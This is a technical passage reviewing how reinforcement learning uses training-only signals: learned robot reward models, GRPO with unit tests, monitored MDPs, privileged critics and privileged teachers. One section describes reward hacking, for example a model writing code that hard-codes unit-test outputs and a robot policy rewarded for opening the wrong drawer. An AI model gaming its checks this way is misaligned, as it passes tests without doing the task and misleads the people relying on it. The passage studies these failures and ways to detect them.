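| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
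|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the models' accuracy, since Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an average error of 0.91. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it.

Other learned rewards have produced large gains on physical robots. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) raised a robot arm's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, needing people only to reset the scene. The same procedure reached 55% with RoboReward's smaller model as the reward.

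Robometer's training used more than a million recordings, including many failed attempts. Progress is hard to judge at each moment of a failed attempt, but a success is clearly better than a failure, so the model also learned to choose the better of two videos. Liang and colleagues measured how well its scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model trained only to estimate progress on successful videos scored 0.31. Adding comparisons between videos raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

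A learned reward model can also replace a person who gives rewards by pressing keys. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a robot arm learned to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube this way. People still guided the arm during training, but less and less often. RoboReward did not work well in this setup because it did not reliably distinguish near-successes from successes.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, reports the broadest accuracy test so far, comparing 27 reward models and settings on 1,117 videos of real robots. When the three best models scored several attempts at the same task, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half the time for a random choice. A person could use these models to select good attempts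 for further training.

The models were much worse at detecting setbacks, such as a robot dropping an object it had already picked up. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol received the images in order, it found only 24% of the setbacks, although 74% of those it reported were real. When it compared two images at a time, it found 36%, but only a third of those it reported were real. It was especially hard to detect that an object had been put in the wrong place, because this looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. No model could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment, and most of those that compared pairs of images still reported progress when the view showed nothing of the task.

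More cameras helped some of the models. Robo-Dopamine is a reward model that can take several camera views separately. One version found 52% of setbacks with one view and 57% with several, and the share of its reported setbacks that were real rose from 16% to 22%. That share is still too low for a reward at every step, since roughly four of every five penalties for a setback would be mistaken.

### Answer keys and unit tests

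Language models also learn from rewards measured by tools that are present only in training. For math problems, the tools are an answer key and a program that checks the model's answers against it. For programming problems, they are unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the outputs.

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and the checking program gives attempt i a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage, which takes the place of R − b in the policy-gradient update:

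A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two receive a reward of 1 and six receive 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and those in the other six less probable.

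GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so it needs no critic. Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count more. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and usually penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence.

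All tokens in an attempt share its advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more probable. When a wrong solution contains nine good steps and one mistake, all ten steps become less probable. These unwanted changes partly average out over many attempts. The answer key records only the final answer, so it can't be used to locate the mistake.

### When the supervisor leaves the room

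In the examples so far, every training attempt has had a reward, but a sensor can fail or a supervisor can go home while the robot keeps working, which leaves some attempts without a measured reward. Parisi and colleagues proposed monitored Markov decision processes in 2024 to describe this case. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards.

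At each step, the environment produces a reward r_E and the monitor produces a reward r_M, which is often a cost. The agent sees r_M, but instead of r_E it sees

r̂ = r_E if the monitor reveals the reward, and r̂ = ⊥ if the monitor hides it.

The symbol ⊥ means that the agent receives no number, which is different from a reward of zero. The agent has to maximise the expected value of Σ γ^t (r_E + r_M), where t is the time step and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. The sum includes r_E whether or not the agent sees it. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* with a supervisor who leaves. The task stays the same, and the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

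Suppose that a robot earns r_E = 1 for watering a dry plant and can call the supervisor back, which reduces its total reward by 0.2 per plant. Ignoring the discount, the robot earns 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 for watering ten plants with the supervisor watching and 10 without. An algorithm that records hidden rewards as zero computes 8 and 0 instead, so it trains the robot to call the supervisor every time. A better algorithm uses the watched steps to learn a reward model, which estimates r_E from the state of the plant and the robot's action. The model's inputs exclude whether the supervisor is present, because that does not change the reward for watering. The algorithm then fills in the hidden rewards with the model's estimates.

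Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, ran a simulation with these rewards and costs. The agent that counted hidden rewards as zero asked for monitoring at every step. Another agent, which skipped steps with hidden rewards in training, asked whenever it watered. The agent with a reward model soon stopped asking and still watered the plants.

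Hidden rewards also break optimism, a standard method of exploration in which many algorithms assume that an untried action has a high value, try it, and lower the estimate if the reward is lower than expected. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent at the left end and a large coin at the far right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. Without the button, its estimates for both coins stay equally high, so it takes the nearer one. It never pushes the button, because it expects only the penalty from doing so, and therefore never learns that the far coin is worth more.

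To learn the best policy, the agent has to take an action it believes is worse. Parisi and colleagues have the agent count how often it has tried each combination of state and action. If (log t)/N is above a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the count for the least-tried combination, the agent explores by heading for that combination, whatever its estimated value. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. After 1,000 steps, log t is about 6.9, so with a threshold of 1 the agent explores until it has tried every combination at least seven times. Exploration becomes rarer because log t grows slowly.

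This works only if the agent can see each reward under some condition. If a reward is always hidden, trying the action more often reveals nothing, and an optimistic agent keeps returning to it. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent assume the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward it has never seen. If one path leads to gold and another leads to either treasure or a snake, and the agent can never see which, it takes the path to the gold. An agent that assumed the worst from the start would also avoid actions whose rewards are merely hard to observe, so a separate exploration rule first makes it try these actions often enough to see their rewards.

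Assuming that an unseen reward is the lowest possible is very cautious when rewards are visible in similar situations. In another simulation by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, the agent saw rewards only in the left half of a room, but a neural network trained on them led it to water plants properly in both halves. When the right half also contained cacti, which carried a penalty for watering, the agent watered them about as often as the other plants. It had never seen a reward for a cactus, and the network treated cacti like the other plants.

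Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced such errors by training 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' estimates are mostly similar for familiar plants but can differ widely for unfamiliar ones. The researchers repeatedly drew ten of the models and trained the policy on the one with the lowest reward estimates. In a room with new kinds of plant, this policy watered one unfamiliar kind about a fifth as often as before and the ordinary plants slightly more. This method limits the damage from a wrong estimate, but only a visible reward can correct the estimate, and a deployed agent may never receive one.

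### Passing the test without doing the task

An instrument measures something that usually accompanies success, but training can raise the measurement without making the model more successful. Suppose three unit tests check a function for sorting lists. A program that stores the three expected outputs passes them all but can't sort any other list. If a language model writes such a program, GRPO gives it the same advantage as a real solution, and the model becomes more likely to write one again.

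Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward on a physical robot arm. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object. A high score also ended the attempt, so the arm could not put the object down and find the right one, and the training update made the mistake more likely. They attribute RoboReward's success rate of only 55% to this problem.

Luo and colleagues then measured the same kind of failure with Robometer. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained a policy with Robometer's score as the reward and checked what the arm had done using the simulator's exact drawer positions, which Robometer did not receive.

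Over five training runs with Robometer, task success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the arm opened the wrong (upper) drawer and left the task undone rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's measurement instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. Judged by success rate alone, training with Robometer would have appeared to be working.

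Testing the reward model beforehand would probably have missed the problem too. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of the failures hardly anything happened, which makes them easy to recognise. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, close to chance.

The training method explains why both outcomes became more common. Training often maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy π_0. The best policy for this objective gives an attempt τ with score r(τ) a probability proportional to

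π_0(τ) e^(r(τ)/β).

When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. For example, if every attempt received its group's average score and β were 0.5, the formula would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while reducing the share of remaining failures. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even though they score below successes, because they score higher than doing nothing.

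This suggests that, before training, people can label the initial policy's attempts, score them with the reward model, and check whether a particular failure scores above average. If the failure can replace only one other outcome, they should compare its score with that outcome's score instead. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts and predicted correctly in all nine cases that Luo and colleagues studied. They made seven of those predictions before training.

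They also corrected the reward in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction does not mention to its original position and redraws the images. Robometer then scores the new images, in which the upper drawer has not moved. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

Luo and colleagues tested the trained policies on a physical robot arm without further training. The percentages in each row of the table are out of 120 trials.

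| Reward used in training | Task success | Wrong drawer opened, task failed |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's measurement | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on the redrawn images | 18.3 | 10.8 |

The success rates of the three trained policies differ by less than the margin of error, but the gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and each of the other two rewards exceeds it. In a second task, stacking a red cube on a block beside a similar cube, ordinary Robometer training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in one arrangement. With the redrawn images, this share fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

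The correction needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that tracks every object's position and can restore it. On a physical robot, someone would have to put the other objects back by hand after each attempt and photograph the scene again. The correction also fixes only scoring errors caused by moving the wrong object. If Robometer scored a nearly open drawer as open, redrawing the images would not correct the error.

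## Critics that see the hidden state

Besides supplying a reward, a simulator stores the position and speed of every object. Engineers can give these numbers to the critic while the policy receives only what the robot's sensors will measure. Researchers call this an asymmetric actor-critic (the "actor" is the policy), and they discard the critic after training.

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained a robot arm to pick up, push and move a block. The policy received camera images with depth, about 40,000 numbers each, while the critic received the simulator's short list of positions and velocities. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. Training brings Q(s, a) closer to r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ (here 0.98) gives later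 rewards less weight. Using the critic's own next estimate as part of the target is called bootstrapping. Training also adjusts the policy so that its action for each image gets a higher estimate from the critic.

The physical arm succeeded in all 15 trials, five per task, without any training on real images. When the critic, like the policy, received images instead of the state, the arm failed all 15. A policy that copied one trained on the full state succeeded in three. Even with the privileged critic, the arm failed every trial when training left out random changes to the simulator's textures, lighting and camera position.

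In these tasks, the camera had an almost unobstructed view of the whole workspace, so Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, consider them effectively fully observable. The critic did not have to locate the block from pixels, but the state contained little that the policy could not see. Baisero and Amato asked what happens when the policy cannot see part of the state.

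### Averaging over the possible states

Let h be the history of observations and actions so far, and s the hidden state. Q(h, s, a) is the expected future reward if the policy takes action a and then continues as usual. With this critic, the policy gradient is

∇J = E[Σ_t γ^t Q(h_t, s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t | h_t)],

where J is the expected total reward and E is the average over attempts. The state appears in the critic but not in the policy.

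Many states can be compatible with the same history. Averaging over them, weighted by their probabilities, gives

Σ_s p(s | h) Q(h, s, a) = Q(h, a),

which is the expected future reward given only the history and the action. The policy chooses a from h alone, so the probabilities p(s | h) are the same whichever action it takes. The factor ∇ log π(a | h) does not depend on s either. The average update is therefore Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h), the same as with a perfect critic that never receives the state. In statistical terms, the privileged critic leaves the gradient unbiased.

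Suppose an object is equally likely to be in the left or the right drawer of a desk. Opening the correct drawer earns 1, and opening the wrong one ends the attempt with 0. For the action "open left", the privileged critic gives 1 if the object is in the left drawer and 0 if it is in the right. If g stands for ∇ log π(left | h), half of the updates after opening the left drawer are g and half are 0, so the average is 0.5g. A critic that does not see the state would give 0.5, making every update 0.5g. The same holds for the right drawer, so the policy does not favour either drawer.

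Individual updates vary more with the privileged critic than with a perfect critic that sees only the history h. The state's advantage is that it makes the critic easier to learn. Baisero and Amato argue that Q(h, a) already contains everything the policy update needs, and that the state is a useful summary of a long and complicated history.

The argument fails if the current action influences the privileged information. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) give a sufficient condition for a critic used as a baseline: the privileged information is independent of the current action, given what the policy sees. A critic that received the final outcome of the attempt would violate this condition. It could predict the total reward perfectly, so reward minus baseline would be zero for every action and the policy would learn nothing.

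### Learning to look before acting

Now the robot can look into both drawers first, for a penalty of 0.1. If the policy already opens the correct drawer after looking, then looking is worth 0.9 in both states. Opening a drawer without looking is worth 0.5 on average. Training therefore makes looking more common, even though the critic receives the object's location without it.

This works because the critic predicts the rewards of a policy that does not receive the location. A policy that did receive it would immediately open the correct drawer and earn a reward of 1, so a student copying it would never learn to look.

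Looking raises the expected reward only if the policy can use what it sees. If the robot still opens a random drawer after looking, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and training discourages looking. Even with a privileged critic, the robot has to look often enough by chance to learn how what it sees relates to which drawer it should open.

The hidden state can make the connection easier to learn, though. Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs each. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent must choose a side at a fork and can first visit a priest to find out which side is heaven. The agent learned to visit the priest first only when the critic received both the history and the state. That critic assigned a higher value to being at the fork if the agent had already visited the priest.

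### A critic without the history

A simpler critic receives the state but not the history. In the drawer example, it cannot distinguish a robot that has looked from one that has not, because the object and the robot are in the same places in both cases.

Suppose the policy looks in 10% of attempts and otherwise opens a random drawer. Its expected reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54 before it looks and 1 after. In 100 attempts, the critic sees the state 100 times before any look and 10 times after one, so it learns the average, about 0.58.

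Many algorithms score an action as r + V(next) − V(current), where V is the critic's estimate of future reward before the action is chosen. The table shows the average scores, ignoring the discount γ.

| Action | Critic with history and state | Critic with state only |
|---|---|---|
| Look | −0.1 + 1 − 0.54 = 0.36 | −0.1 + 0.58 − 0.58 = −0.10 |
| Open a random drawer | 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04 | 0.5 − 0.58 = −0.08 |

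With the state-only critic, looking scores lower than guessing, so training makes looking rarer. The error comes from bootstrapping. If the algorithm used the actual total reward and only subtracted the critic's estimate as a baseline, looking would score 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32 and guessing would score −0.08, so looking would correctly rank higher.

Baisero and Amato prove that a critic that sees only the state is biased in general. Its target is often not well defined, because the same state has a different average value at each step. For example, the robot cannot have looked yet at the first step of an attempt, but it may have by the second. In their experiments, the state-only critic was competitive on only one of the eight tasks.

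The bias can also be small. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to use its camera to catch another drone, with 20 runs per critic. The state-only critic did as well as their best alternative in an open arena, and only slightly worse when a wall could hide the other drone. Their algorithm also scored actions using actual rewards over many steps, which probably reduced the bias.

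A critic that processes the history usually needs its own recurrent network, which reads the observations one by one and updates a memory. This doubles the recurrent computation in training. The main result of Louette and colleagues is a proof that the critic can use the policy's memory instead, as long as it also receives the state. This works because the policy's future actions depend on the past only through this memory, and the environment's future depends on the state and those actions. In both arenas, sharing the memory made training faster and gave at least as high a final reward as using a separate network.

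### Aliasing and the errors that remain

A policy's memory has a fixed size, so it can lose information. Aliasing occurs when two histories that imply different things about the hidden state leave the policy with the same memory. For example, a robot that remembers only its last few images may forget which drawer held the object.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, calculated how aliasing affects learning after a limited number of updates. They compared a critic Q(z, a), where z is here the policy's memory, with a privileged critic Q(s, z, a). Both bootstrap from their own estimates m steps later. For the critic without the state, the error is at most

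ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias.

The bound for the privileged critic has the same form without the last term, which is

ε_alias = 2/(1 − γ) × ‖E[Σ_k γ^(km) d(b̂_km, b_km)]‖.

Here b is the probability distribution over hidden states given the full history, and b̂ is the distribution given only the memory. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, and the outer bars denote a root-mean-square average over the situations the policy encounters. If the robot observed the object on the left but its memory no longer holds that observation, b is (1, 0), b̂ is (0.5, 0.5) and d is 0.5.

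The term arises because the memory determines the probabilities of what happens next only when combined with the state, so bootstrapping from the memory alone can settle on wrong values.

The privileged critic still has the other errors. The term ε_td comes from the limited number of updates, and halving it takes 16 times as many updates. The analysis assumes that the critic is a weighted sum of given features, and ε_app measures how far the best such sum is from the true values. The critic trains using estimates for the situations m steps later, and ε_shift comes from the difference between those situations and the ones on which it trains.

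A privileged critic can make one of the policy's errors larger. The algorithm finds each policy update by fitting the critic's scores with a function of the memory and the action. If the scores also vary with the hidden state, the fit may be worse.

The bound explains why the state helps, but it is too loose to predict by how much. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no total reward can exceed 10, yet ε_alias is 20 × 5 = 100 if d is 0.5 at every step and m = 1. The analysis also assumes a fixed memory, whereas most systems learn what to remember. A better critic does not restore what the memory has lost, and Lambrechts and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best policy that has the same memory.

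Experiments with delayed observations show this limit. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, trained policies whose observations arrived up to 16 steps late. The critic also received the current state, which required no extra sensors because the algorithm could fill it in once the delayed observation arrived. Adding this state to the critic's input, with the algorithm otherwise unchanged, raised the average score across delays on six of eight simulated tasks. On balancing a pendulum, the average rose from 0.18 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. With delays of 16 steps, however, the policies still performed poorly.

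### Choosing what the critic receives

Outside a simulator, engineers rarely have the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the gradient. The signal could be an extra camera or the action an expert with full information would take. The proof is the same averaging argument, with the signal in place of the state. Because a useless signal also leaves the gradient unbiased, the proof does not help engineers choose among signals, and the paper proposes two tests for doing so.

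One test needs no trained policy. It takes recorded attempts, which can come from random behaviour, and predicts both the future reward and the signal from the history and action. It then checks whether the two prediction errors are related. Repeatedly shuffling the reward errors between attempts shows how strong a relation could arise by chance. The other test trains one critic with the signal and one without, and checks whether the one with the signal predicts future reward more accurately.

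Ebi and colleagues tried both on an artificial environment whose state has five features. The policy received features 1 and 2, while the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. In the table, a small p-value means that the result would be unlikely if the signal were useless. The last column is the sum of the rewards measured during training. All values are averages over ten runs.

| Features given to the critic | p-value, prediction errors | p-value, two critics | Reward (thousands) |
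|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | – | 106 |
| 1, 2 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 107 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 108 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 107 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 123 |
| All five | 0.04 | 0.07 | 119 |

Both tests gave the strongest evidence for the signal with the highest reward, but they don't reliably predict the size of the gain. Features 1 to 4 clearly improved the critic's predictions but barely increased the reward. The rewards also varied by 16,000 to 20,000 between runs, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

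On twelve benchmark tasks, critics with selected signals often matched or outperformed critics with the full state. But critics with the full state did slightly better on one Heaven-Hell task, and a critic with no privileged signal did best on a task that required remembering the first observation.

### Robots that learn to look around

In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used privileged critics to train physical robots to search for objects. They could not run the millions of attempts possible in a simulator, so they started from recorded demonstrations, many of them flawed.

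Their method, asymmetric advantage-weighted regression, trains the policy to imitate recorded actions but gives more weight to those that the critic rates highly. It maximises the average of

e^(A(s, z, a)/β) log π(a | z),

where z is again the policy's memory and the advantage A(s, z, a) is how much better the action is than the average one in that situation. With β = 0.5, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets 0.37.

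This can differ from maximising the average advantage while staying close to the recorded behaviour, although Hu and colleagues present the two as equivalent, because the average of an exponential is not the exponential of the average. In the drawer example, opening a given drawer has an advantage of 0.46 or −0.54, depending on the state, and looking always has 0.36. With β = 0.5, one round of reweighting raises the share of looking from 10% to 14%. With β = 0.1, the lucky guesses get such large weights that the share falls to 8%, so the method can favour guessing if β is too small.

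The method nevertheless worked well in experiments on three simulated and five physical tasks. In one simulated task, the object could lie outside the camera's view. The robot learned to scan the workspace and succeeded every time, compared with 80% for a student that copied a privileged policy.

In a physical task, a robot arm had to pick up a piece of candy using only its joint positions and the candy's starting position. The critic also received estimates of the candy's current position. After training on 100 demonstrations and 1,200 steps of practice, the arm succeeded in 89% of trials. The same method without privileged information reached 55%, and simple imitation of the successful demonstrations reached 41%.

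In the other four physical tasks, the robot used a camera on its wrist to search shelves and cabinets for an object, which was a toy pineapple or duck in the two bookshelf tasks. The critic also received bounding boxes and segmentation masks of the object. Training used about 30 to 150 demonstrations per task, without further practice. Once the policy had found the object, a general-purpose robot model called π0 took over and tried to grasp it. The table shows how often the grasp succeeded, in percent.

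| Search method | Bookshelf-P | Bookshelf-D | Shelf and cabinet | Complex scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged critic | 44 | 44 | 40 | 50 |
| Same method, ordinary critic | 0 | 17 | 10 | 40 |
| Imitation of successful demonstrations | 20 | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Programmed search of every hiding place | 44 | 22 | 45 | 30 |
| π0 alone | 17 | 33 | 10 | 20 |

The ordinary critic is the fairest comparison, since only the critic's inputs differ. The programmed search succeeded about as often on two tasks, but it took 105 to 297 steps on average, compared with 27 to 46 for the policy trained with the privileged critic. Success rates were modest partly because π0 often failed to grasp the object after the policy had found it.

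### Samples and compute

Access to the hidden state can reduce the number of samples needed without making the computation easy. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies environments whose observations carry at least some information about every difference in the hidden state. For earlier algorithms that never receive the state, the guarantees in this case require a quasi-polynomial number of samples, which grows roughly as n^(log n) with the problem size n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, but n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, is about 20 trillion.

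When the state is available during training, Cai and colleagues' algorithm needs only a polynomial number of samples. It learns to estimate the probability of each hidden state from the history and weights the critic's values by these probabilities. The computing time remains quasi-polynomial because the policy still has to plan without knowing the state.

In practice, giving the critic the hidden state can determine whether training works at all. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) reports that, for a vehicle with failing thrusters, a controller without memory succeeded in 4.8% of tests when trained with an ordinary critic and 66.4% when trained with a critic that received the true faults. Also adding memory to the controller raised the success rate only to about 70%, so most of the gain came from the critic.

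A critic also takes computing time, especially for language models, where it is often as large as the policy. Wei and colleagues compared training with critics to GRPO, which replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of attempts. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. For mathematics problems, the critic received the reference answer and a worked solution.

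Algorithms with critics generally did better than GRPO, which has no critic, when each update used few attempts. GRPO caught up at 256 to 1,024 attempts per update on mathematics, depending on how heavily the critic-based algorithm relied on bootstrapping, and at 2,048 on longer tasks in a computer terminal. At those sizes and above, GRPO gave similar results with less computation. All the critics were privileged, so the comparison measures the value of having a critic but not the separate value of the extra information.

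Privileged information can also reduce the compute a critic needs. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), critics that were smaller than the policy but received privileged information explained 66% and 63% of the variation in rewards for two language models. Ordinary critics as large as the policy explained 45% and 56%.

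## Imitating a policy that sees the hidden state

A policy trained with a privileged critic still has to find good behaviour by trial and error. Engineers can instead give the hidden state to a teacher policy and train a student policy to copy its actions, so the student receives a target action at every step rather than a score. But if the teacher's actions depend on information the student cannot observe, copying them can produce worse behaviour than learning without a teacher.

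### A driving teacher that sees the map

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, trained a driving policy in the simulator CARLA in two stages. They first trained a teacher network that receives the car's speed and an exact overhead map of the surrounding road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic light colours. The teacher outputs a series of points for the car to drive through, and a simple controller converts them into steering, throttle and braking. The teacher learned from about four hours of driving by a programmed autopilot.

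In the second stage, a student network learned to output the same points from the speed and the image of a single forward-facing camera.

It isn't obvious why the second stage should help, since the teacher only imitates the autopilot. To find out, Chen and colleagues trained the student in five ways and tested each version on routes with several turns, in a town and weather absent from training. The table shows how often each reached its destination, in percent.

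| Training of the student | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitates the autopilot directly | 20 |
| Imitates the teacher on recorded drives | 16 |
| Imitates the teacher in situations the student reaches itself | 64 |
| Imitates the teacher's answers to all commands on recorded drives | 96 |
| Both of these additions | 100 |

The commands come from a navigation system, which tells the car to follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight. A recorded drive contains only one command at each moment, but the teacher can output points for all four. Replacing the autopilot with the teacher helped only when the teacher supplied answers missing from the recordings.

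Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the map from the camera image and giving the predicted map to a driving network. This method succeeded on at most 62% of the same routes because slightly unfamiliar images produced wrong maps. As with the pathologist's report, predicting the privileged information first was harder than learning the task.

A test on a newer version of CARLA also counted serious collisions as failures. In regular traffic and familiar weather, the student succeeded on 94% of routes and the teacher on 95%. In unfamiliar weather, the student fell to 62% and the teacher to 93%. The map does not show the weather, so the student's drop probably came from its vision rather than from missing information in the image.

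### The student drives and the teacher labels

The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, trains the student only on situations that the teacher or another expert has reached. A student that makes a mistake in 1% of steps will make at least one in 63% of 100-step drives. A mistake may take the car toward the kerb, where the camera shows views that never occurred in the expert's drives, and further mistakes become more likely.

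DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this problem. The student drives, and the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The algorithm adds these examples to the training data, retrains the student on all of it and repeats. If the student drifts toward the kerb, the new examples show how to steer back.

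DAgger needs a teacher that can provide an action in any situation, so the teacher can be a policy with access to the simulator's state but not a recording. In the driving experiment, training on recorded drives before using DAgger was faster than using DAgger alone, and the resulting students were equally good.

Cai and colleagues name legged robots as another successful use of privileged teachers.

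### Why copying a perfect teacher can fail

DAgger fills gaps in the training data, but it cannot resolve contradictory labels for the same observation. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a "lighthouse" world. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves one cell left or right at each step. The goal is at −10 or +10 with equal probability. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight there in 10 steps. The student has a perfect memory but sees only one cell ahead.

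Until the student has seen an end of the line, the teacher's label is "left" in half the training cases and "right" in the other half. The student that best matches these labels chooses each direction with probability 0.5, so it wanders at random until it reaches −9 or +9, where it can see an end.

Let T(p) be the average number of steps this takes from position p. Since each step leads to p − 1 or p + 1 with equal probability,

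T(p) = 1 + ½T(p − 1) + ½T(p + 1), with T(−9) = T(9) = 0.

The solution is T(p) = 81 − p², so a student starting at position 0 wanders for 81 steps on average. The goal is then either 1 step ahead or 19 steps back, with equal probability, which adds 10 steps on average and brings the total to 91.

The best student with the same limited view and memory picks a direction and keeps to it until it sees an end, which takes 9 steps. It then needs 10 more on average, for a total of 19. The limited view therefore adds 9 steps compared with the teacher, and imitation adds another 72. With the goal at −100 or +100, the imitator would need 99² + 100 = 9,901 steps on average and the best student 199.

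Weihs and colleagues prove that the best imitator averages the teacher's choices over the hidden states that fit its observation, just as the best student in supervised learning predicts ḡ(x).

The figure of 91 steps applies when both labels stay equally common whichever way the student has walked, as they do in DAgger. In recordings of the teacher's own walks, however, a first step to the left is always followed by more steps to the left. A student with memory that learned from these recordings would treat its own random first step as evidence of where the goal is. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the latching effect. The student would keep walking in that direction, and if the goal is not there, the recordings contain no example of turning back for it to learn from.

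Imitation can also make a student take bad risks. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces four doors. One always hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed ten-digit code of 0s, 1s and 2s. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2, and their order changes with each attempt. The teacher knows the order and opens the door with the reward of 2. The imitator can't see the order, so it picks one of the three at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67 on average, while the best student enters the code and earns 1. Switching from imitation to reinforcement learning later may not help, because the student must unlearn its habit and then find one code among 59,049.

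### When the teacher's action is predictable

The imitation gap disappears if the student's observation is enough to predict the teacher's action. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, express this as a conditional independence, which is equivalent to

P(a_T | o_T, o_S) = P(a_T | o_S),

where a_T is the teacher's action and o_T and o_S are the observations of the teacher and the student. The student does not need to work out the whole hidden state. A driving teacher may receive the speed of a car three streets away, but the student loses nothing if that speed never affects the teacher's driving.

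Even a small mismatch can greatly reduce the reward in a long task. Mammadov and colleagues cite an upper bound on the lost reward of 2√2 R√ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward per step, ε is the mismatch between the two policies and γ is the discount. If R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε is only 0.0001, the bound is 2.8, more than a quarter of the largest possible total reward of 10.

Song and colleagues measure how well the student could identify the hidden state. Let b(s) be the probability of state s given everything the student has observed and done. The decodability error at a step is the average of

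1 − max_s b(s),

which is the probability that the most likely state is the wrong one. In the lighthouse, it is 0.5 until the student sees an end of the line and zero afterwards.

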